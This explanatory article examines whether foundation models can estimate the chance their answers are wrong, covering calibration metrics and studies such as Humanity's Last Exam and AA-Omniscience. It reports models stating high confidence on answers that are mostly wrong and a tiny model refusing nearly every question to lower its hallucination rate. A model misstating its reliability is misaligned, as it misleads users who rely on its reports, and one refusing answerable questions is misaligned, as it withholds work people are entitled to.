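# Foundation models' knowledge of their own uncertainty, and the missing statistical protocol for measuring it

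## What would it mean for a model to know how uncertain its output is?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer pretrains on broad data, such as text from the internet, and then adapts to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which takes in and produces text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so the wording often gives readers little help in spotting errors. Output uncertainty is the likelihood that a particular output is wrong. It differs from the margin of error on a benchmark score, which describes how precisely a test measures a model's average performance.

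Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as machine learning systems that "know what they don't know". Such a chatbot could print a confidence score beside each answer, so that users could rely on answers with high scores and check those with low ones. A common claim is that foundation models are far from this goal, that they cannot reliably tell how likely their own outputs are to be wrong, and that no agreed statistical procedure exists for measuring or reporting that likelihood. On the question of procedure, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of literature up to May 2025, found it unclear whether any advanced method robustly beats a simple baseline for models working without task examples.

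"Cannot" is a strong word, though. "Know" here covers several abilities, and a model may have some without the others, so it may fail one test of self-knowledge and pass another.

### Four abilities under one word

Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply the idea to language models and finds no consensus on what it means there. For output uncertainty, it helps to separate four things.

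A model may hold information about its likely error. This only requires that something inside the model, such as a pattern of activity, differs between its right and wrong answers. An observer with access to that pattern could then predict errors, even if the model's text contains no mention of them.

A model can have this information without reporting it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that appear to maintain internal signals of uncertainty but often fail to convey them. Liu and colleagues point out that a report can fail by disagreeing with either the internal signal or the facts. If the internal signal is overconfident, even a faithful report of it will mislead the user.

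A model's reports of its uncertainty should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Australia and, asked separately, gives "Sydney" 0.7. Either number might be reasonable on its own, but only one answer is right, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) turns requirements of this sort into tests. One test uses two-step questions. A model must get the second step right to get the whole question right, so its confidence in the whole should never exceed its confidence in the second step once it has the answer to the first. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, confidence estimated from repeated answers broke this rule on 31% of questions. The paper acknowledges that the fault may lie in the model or in the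 estimation method, but in either case the numbers do not behave like probabilities.

The last ability is acting on uncertainty, for instance by abstaining (declining to answer). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two stages, in which the model forms a confidence and a policy then compares it with a threshold. A model with excellent information about its errors will still answer everything if its threshold is very low. The paper leaves Llama 3.1 70B out of its analysis because the model abstained on only 4% of questions. That figure alone can't show whether the model lacked information about its errors or had it and answered anyway.

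### Why the probability of a sentence is not the probability that it is true

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score zᵢ, the logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

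P(w₁ w₂ … w_T | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(w_T | question, w₁ … w_T₋₁)

This product is the probability that the model will write that exact string, not the model's confidence that the answer is correct.

The probability a model gives to one string can understate its confidence in an answer, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Rudner and Toner make this point with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.60. It begins with "It" with probability 0.35, continues with "is" with probability 0.98 and finishes with "Paris" with probability 0.99, so "It is Paris" has probability 0.35 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.34. Anyone who looks only at "Paris" would call the model 60% confident, although the two strings give the same correct answer and have a combined probability of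 94%.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this splitting its name. In its example, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher score than "Canada", but "Canada" scores higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A.", a much rarer string. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all wordings of an answer minus the probability of the listed wording, summed over the answer choices. For "Paris" alone the loss is 0.34. The same paper notes that the splitting cannot change which option ranks first if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. So a model can pick the right answer even when the probability of the listed string badly understates how much of the model's output supports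 that answer.

Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer fixes the simple cases. A deeper difficulty is that the probability of writing an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If training rewards a model for predicting the next toss accurately, its best policy is to answer "heads" every time. It should then write "heads" with probability 1, even though the probability that "heads" is correct is still 0.6. Probabilities learned from plain text have a different problem, because text is a skewed record of the world. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

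Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what the literature calls overconfidence in these token probabilities is a category error, and that to get the probability of an event, one should ask the model to state it. They are right about what token probabilities mean, but these probabilities can still be useful. In the multiple-choice experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, every answer was a single digit, so the probability could not be split among different wordings of the same answer. There, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' verbal confidence ratings did.

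### Three routes to a confidence number

A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that an output is correct. Three methods of obtaining one use only the model's outputs, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 20 times, with random sampling turned on, and it replies "Canberra" 9 times, "It is Canberra" 5 times, "Sydney" 5 times and "Melbourne" once.

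- Token probability: the software reads off the probability of the string "Canberra", say 0.45.
- Self-report: a follow-up prompt asks how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model writes "95%". This is stated confidence, or "verbalized confidence" in much of the literature.
- Sampling agreement: 14 of the 20 replies mean Canberra, so the confidence is 14/20 = 0.70.

The same model has now produced 0.45, 0.95 and 0.70 for the same question. Other methods are hybrids, such as the "logit-based" method that Matta and colleagues test. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). If the two words had probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08, the result would be 0.90. The method uses token probabilities, but the tokens express the model's verdict on its answer, so it is also a kind of self-report. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia,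 Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further families of methods, which read the model's internal activity or train a second model to predict the first one's errors.

Each route relies on an assumption. Self-report requires that the model have usable access to its own state and be able to put it into numbers. Sampling agreement requires that the spread of answers reflect the model's uncertainty about which answer is right. Matta and colleagues call this premise sampling faithfulness, and most users of the method leave it unstated. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gives some reason to doubt it. The paper reports an experiment that asked models to output "1" with a given probability p and "0" otherwise. In every model tested, the share of 1s rose in a step rather than smoothly as p increased. This does not refute the premise, because following an instructed probability is a different task from answering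 a factual question, but it does show that the frequency of an output can differ from a probability stated in the prompt.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that sampling agreement is also coarse. With 20 samples, agreement can vary only in steps of 0.05, and the statistical error is larger than that. If the replies are independent draws and 14 of 20 agree, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.85.

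The meaning of disagreement between samples also depends on the question. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a model alternates between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question, as with a coin toss, and learning more about the coin's bias will not remove it. The request "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, so 20 different replies would not indicate ignorance. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to agreement-based methods with the request "Tell me a joke", where a model that always gave the same answer would be a poor one.

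### Scoring the numbers

One question cannot show which of 0.45, 0.95 and 0.70 was the right confidence. The answer, Canberra, is correct, and that is compatible with any confidence above zero. Checking confidence requires many answers and a correctness function, which is a rule or judge that decides which answers count as right.

One property to check is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

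P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is a different property, which requires the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five on geography and five on chemistry. It gives each geography answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets four right. It gives each chemistry answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right. Its overall accuracy is 6 out of 10.

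The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins by confidence. In each bin m, containing nₘ answers, it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and it averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

This example has two occupied bins, so ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. The best possible score is zero. ECE can change with the choice of bins. Some researchers report a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average.

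The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The four right geography answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. In chemistry, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

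For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

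Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The bet wins the 12 pairs in which a right geography answer is paired with a wrong chemistry answer. It loses the 2 in which a right chemistry answer is paired with the wrong geography answer. The other 10 are ties because both answers are from the same subject. Counting each tie as half a win, the score is (12 + 5) / 24 ≈ 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

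If we replace each of the model's confidences with 0.6, its overall accuracy, all ten answers fall into one bin whose accuracy is also 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. For contrast, the last row of the table divides the original confidences by ten.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in geography, 0.6 in chemistry | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
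| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 in geography, 0.06 in chemistry | 0.525 | 0.510 | 0.71 |

The constant has the best ECE of the three, but it carries no information about which answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting ECE by itself for this reason. Reporting AUROC alone is no safer, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and so does not penalize a model for assigning 9% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time.

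The constant is perfectly calibrated only because the test mixes the subjects equally. It is 0.2 too low for geography and 0.2 too high for chemistry, and these errors cancel. Calibration is therefore a property of a confidence rule together with a set of questions, as Matta and colleagues stress, and good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on the questions a particular user asks.

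A confidence rule can score well on both properties while ignoring the answer itself. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored a rule that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They regard such a rule as uninformative in practice, which seems too harsh, since telling hard questions from easy ones is useful for deciding when to abstain. But the rule can't help anyone choose between two conflicting answers to the same question. The model in the ten-answer example has the same limitation, because its AUROC of 0.71 comes entirely from the difference between geography and chemistry.

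A statistical protocol is an agreement, made before testing, on which probability to estimate and for which questions, how to obtain the model's confidence, how to score it, and what to report. Without one, two laboratories can publish calibration errors for the same model that readers have no sound way to compare, because one used the model's stated confidence on trivia questions and the other used how often its sampled answers agreed on chemistry questions.

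## How closely does stated confidence match accuracy?

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to test because researchers can ask any chatbot for it, including commercial ones whose developers do not release token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), one of the more careful studies, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were chat models, which answer more directly.

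On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. Averaging the paper's results for individual question sets, weighted by the number of questions, gives about 81% and 72% instead, so the nine-point gap is more certain than either average. The gap also varies a great deal between sets, as these averages over the 11 models show.

| Question set | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
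|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four.

The logic-puzzle average combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles. The other seven solved at most 45%, yet their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, got 34% right at 89% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 got 97% right at 82%. These figures cover just 86 of the original 230 puzzles because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable format. Across the whole study, they also dropped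 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". This exclusion affected few responses, but it is an odd choice for a study of uncertainty.

In HaluEval, each prompt supplied an answer the model had not written, described it as the model's own earlier answer, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of these answers were wrong. o3's confidence averaged 54%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, with an ECE of 0.45.

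### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to compare each stated confidence with a known probability, instead of pooling many right and wrong answers. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then states how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables.

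Let qᵢ be the probability that a person of the given sex who reaches age i dies at that age. For someone who has reached age a, the probability that a guess of k is within r years is

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_a₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁) is the probability of surviving from age a to age i. Changing r makes the question easier or harder and leaves everything else the same. Nobody can guess a young man's age at death to within a year with much success, whereas a guess within 20 years for a man of 80 is nearly safe.

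The models adjusted their confidence in the right direction but not far enough. When the guess had to fall within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models. Their mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48. Chat models also gave round numbers more often. Multiples of 5% made up 91% of their stated confidences, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

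Some of the reasoning models may have done well by remembering the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of recall. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% of those from o3, and almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on the 692 questions where the checking model found no evidence of recall, so memory does not explain every good score.

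A more basic limit of LifeEval as a test of self-knowledge is that the uncertainty in its questions is almost entirely aleatoric, arising from the spread of human lifespans. A model could compute every probability correctly from a table without any information about its own errors. LifeEval shows that some models can assign sensible probabilities to a known kind of chance, which is necessary for reporting their own uncertainty but isn't the same skill.

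### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and documented it in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as an explanation for human overconfidence, which doesn't require a motive such as vanity.

Suppose a model has only a rough sense of how difficult each question is. Some hard questions will look easy to it, and some easy ones will look hard. On the hardest questions most of its misjudgements raise its confidence, because there is little room for those questions to look harder than they are. On the easiest questions the misjudgements mostly lower it. Average confidence therefore varies less than accuracy does. In a simple linear version,

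confidence = m + b × (accuracy − m), with b between 0 and 1

so that

confidence − accuracy = (1 − b) × (m − accuracy)

The model is overconfident when accuracy is below m and underconfident when it is above m. On a line through the two LifeEval results above, confidence rises by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy (b ≈ 0.56) and equals accuracy at about 66% (m ≈ 66%).

Noise can make b small, but a model whose confidence doesn't vary with difficulty will produce the same pattern. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty in LifeEval, on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 means that it does not respond. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, as its stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.168.

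The regression account explains why the gap changes sign, but it doesn't determine where m lies. Michael and colleagues suggest that part of the overall overconfidence arises instead because models, like people, don't realize they lack relevant knowledge. Either way, researchers will tend to find models overconfident if they use only hard questions and underconfident if they use only easy ones.

### The extreme case of Humanity's Last Exam

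The best-known figures for miscalibration come from Humanity's Last Exam, an exceptionally hard set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Models are prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* and report root-mean-square calibration error.

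| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

The way the organisers chose the questions makes these numbers larger. They tested each candidate question on several models, including the first four in the table, and accepted questions with exact written answers only if every model failed. They accepted multiple-choice questions if at most one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses.

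A filter of this kind can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a test keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model's accuracy on the test is zero, its confidence is still 80%, and its calibration error is therefore 80%. The effect should be weaker for models that weren't used in the filtering, such as GPT-5, although different models tend to get some of the same questions wrong.

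Two smaller choices have the same effect. The scoring software records a missing confidence as 100%. The organisers also estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. Where the official answer is wrong, the software scores a confident correct answer as a confident error.

A low calibration error was still possible on these questions. GPT-4o could have reached an error of nearly zero by stating 3% confidence on every question, and a model that recognised obscure graduate-level questions as beyond it would have come reasonably close to that. The results are therefore good evidence that most of these models did not recognise such questions. The organisers deliberately left out the questions that the models could answer, so the results are a poor guide to how far to trust the same models' confidence on everyday questions.

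### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models did well on LifeEval, but they can be poorly calibrated on harder questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five question sets. All four were well calibrated on two older sets, where they got more than 90% right, but poorly calibrated on three harder ones, where their stated confidence was typically above 85%.

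Accuracy and calibration error were negatively correlated for every model. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as one would expect from a model that states much the same high confidence on every question, because its calibration error shrinks when the questions get easier even though its self-assessment has not improved. The correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weaker, at −0.69. Each correlation is based on only five question sets.

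Mei and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of two of the models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built around GPT-4's mistakes, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by much more. This makes sense if the model lacks the relevant fact, because further reasoning can lengthen the argument for a wrong answer without supplying the fact. On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, more reasoning increased their confidence.

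Asking a model to criticise its reasoning had mixed results. In one example, o3-mini or a comparable model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. A fresh session, instructed to look for flaws in the reasoning, identified its reliance on biographical guesswork and lowered the confidence to 20%. This method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the improvement may not come from finding real flaws, because a request for flaws is likely to lower confidence in general, which helps any overconfident model.

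### Results from newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private, so that the answers could not appear in training data. Fifty questions involve spatial reasoning and fifty require precise arithmetic. Another fifty ask for a particular word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last fifty are unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

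The benchmark uses the Brier score. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103.

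A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence matches it, so a low score does not by itself show that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. One check is to compare the score with what the model would have gotten by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of answers right, so stating 82.7% every time would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence carried information about which answers were wrong. Some of that information may come only from distinguishing unknowable questions from arithmetic problems.

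ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a human score of 0.105 and suggest that frontier models can match or exceed it. The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The paper gives the volunteer's accuracy as 70.5%, although its figures for the four equally large categories average 66%. Whichever is right, a constant confidence would have earned this person more than 0.20, so the volunteer reached nearly the same score as the best models with fewer correct answers and better judgement about which ones to doubt. One person can't establish how people in general compare with models.

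GPT-5's answers to medical questions are another example of good calibration. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 stated 81% confidence on average and got 83% right, with an ECE of 0.04. But GPT-4o stated 91% and got 78% right, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated 99% and got half right.

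The paper faults all five models for barely lowering their confidence when the prompt warned that clinical details might be missing. The criticism seems misplaced, because the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 answered 84% of the questions correctly under the strongest warning, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still 69%. The wording may have misled the models, since the question often did contain enough information and only the right option was missing. Even so, 69% is far too high for answers that were mostly wrong.

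### Confidence that fits on average and misleads case by case

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. In the basic version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%). But across the four versions of the matching task, its confidence had almost no correlation with its correctness (−0.015), so it didn't help identify the wrong matches.

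DeepSeek V4 also had a correlation near zero. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o (−0.14 to −0.27), so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 had a positive correlation distinguishable from zero, and it was weak (0.12). Claude Fable 5 was also strongly underconfident in the basic version, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence.

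The experiment used more than a thousand sessions, all on the same three texts. Lee chose texts whose style suggests the wrong age, with the teenager's answer being the most formal. A model that relies on stereotypes about age and style will repeat the same confident mistake across sessions, which adds little evidence about how it would do on other texts. Lee therefore presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its figures as general rates. The experiment does show that confidence can be a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct in models from 2026.

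### How far the evidence supports "cannot"

The medical results for GPT-5 refute "cannot" if it means that no model can state a confidence close to its accuracy. But these studies do not show a model whose stated confidence stays reliable from one kind of question to another. GPT-5's calibration error was 4% on medical questions and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the two studies' slightly different formulas cannot explain so large a difference. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, o3 had an ECE of 0.02 when judging supplied answers but 0.22 on reading comprehension, where it stated 76% confidence and got 98% right.

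Stated confidence is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a user cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. Lowering o3's confidence would bring it closer to the model's accuracy on hard questions but further from its accuracy on reading comprehension. To choose the right correction, the user would need to know how hard the question is for that model, which is much of what the confidence was supposed to indicate.

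All these tests also use questions with short answers that a researcher can check against a key. Much of the work people now give to models is longer, such as writing a report or carrying out a task in many steps, and a single confidence level is harder to interpret there. If a report contains 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model could be perfectly calibrated on each claim and still mislead its reader by calling the report "95% reliable", and none of these tests would detect the problem.

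## Can models reason with their uncertainty and act on it?

People and programs can use a model's confidence numbers to calculate, for example, which answers to check or how likely a chain of answers is to be right. These calculations can go wrong even if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, because the individual numbers may be inconsistent with each other.

### Why confidences have to fit together

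Suppose someone asks a model which architect planned the capital of Australia. The question has two steps, since the model must work out that the capital is Canberra and then recall that Walter Burley Griffin planned it. Say the model gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.8 and, once told that the capital is Canberra, gives "Griffin" 0.7. Leaving lucky guesses aside, it must get both steps right, so its confidence in the whole should be

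0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If the model gives the whole question a confidence of 0.75, it breaks this product rule. It also breaks the weaker rule that confidence in the whole question shouldn't exceed confidence in either step, because its confidence in the second step is below 0.75. A program that sends every answer below 0.72 to a human checker would then accept the answer to the whole question but flag the second step, even though that step is easier.

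Matta and colleagues defend these rules with the Dutch book argument, which they trace to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The argument treats a confidence as a fair price for a bet. At the model's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the whole answer is right costs $0.75, and a ticket that pays $1 if the second step is right costs $0.70. If we sell the model the first ticket and buy the second from it, the model is down $0.05 and will lose at least that much in every case. If the whole answer is right, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If only the second step is right, the model owes us another $1. If the second step is wrong, neither ticket pays.

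By the same argument, a model that assigns probability 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.7 to "Sydney" would pay $1.50 for two tickets, at most one of which can pay out $1.

Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question to measure how far their Qwen reasoning model departs from these rules. A perfectly consistent model would score zero in every row below.

| Measurement | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
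|---|---|---|
| How far the total over exclusive answers is from 1 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Gap between the two sides of the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions rated above their own second step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Change in confidence when the question is reworded | 0.025 | 0.163 |

Sampling agreement automatically scores zero in the top row, because shares of the same 16 answers always add up to 1. Stated confidence does very badly there, with an average error of about 5. A model would get that error if it gave six incompatible answers across its 16 attempts and claimed near-certainty for each one.

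Stated confidence does better on the other three rows only because it is nearly always close to 1. A model that states 1.0 for the whole question and for each step satisfies 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0 and never rates the whole above a part, so the 4.9% is not a sign of better reasoning. In the same study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, while sampling agreement reached 0.83.

The 31% is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the model's beliefs or in the estimator. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the violations "model-level failures", a stronger claim than their caveat allows.

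Noise is a third possible source. If a model's true agreement rate were 0.7 on both the whole question and the second step, it would break no rule, but with 16 samples of each, the whole question would look more certain about 42% of the time by chance. The paper argues against noise because sensitivity to rewording grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16. But sensitivity to rewording is a different measurement, so some of the 31% may well be noise.

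Smaller tests on five other models, from the Llama, Gemma and Gemini families, found violation rates between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut one Llama model's average gap on the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144, so the size of the inconsistency can change with the prompt. None of these models is a 2026 frontier model.

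### Declining to answer

Acting sensibly on uncertainty demands less than a full set of consistent probabilities. A model only has to separate the questions it should answer from those it should decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, designed the scoring to counter the incentive to guess that ordinary accuracy scores create. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

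p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so it should answer when p is above 0.5 and decline when p is below. The net score is the total scaled to run from −100 to 100.

A second measure, the hallucination rate, leaves out the questions the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a score of 44 on the original version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The table shows three models' scores on v1.1. The approximate values are calculated from the published ones.

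| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | at most about 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the list. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and didn't attempt the other 10. Its hallucination rate is as high as 69% because the rate counts only the 32 questions it didn't get right. It was right on about three quarters of the questions it attempted. Since a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, many of its guesses may have been worth making.

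If the penalty for a wrong answer were raised to three points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 3 × 5 = 44. Claude Fable 5.1 might decline more often if the prompt described that penalty, but the published results don't include a test of this.

### Self-knowledge or a habit of refusing?

A model can reach a low hallucination rate without being able to tell when it is likely to be wrong, so Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% is weaker evidence of that ability than it seems. Suppose a model would get 5% of questions right if it answered them all, but declines 99% of them at random. It gives wrong answers to just under 1% of all questions, and its hallucination rate is about 1%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the original benchmark in September 2026, also 1%. It probably achieved this by refusing nearly every question, rather than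 because it could tell exceptionally well when it was likely to be wrong.

To tell the two apart, we need to know how often a model is right when it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and was right on about 93% of those. If it had declined at random, it would have been about as accurate on the questions it declined, so it could have got about 93% of the whole test right by answering everything. But no model on the list gets more than 68% right, so Gemini 4 Carbon must be declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

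Artificial Analysis' summary does not give Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy. If it is close to the ceiling of 49%, about 96% of the model's full answers are right, and its choices are at least as selective as Carbon's. If it is only 10%, about 74% of its full answers are right. Carbon's 11% is therefore better evidence against "cannot" than Argon's more striking 4%.

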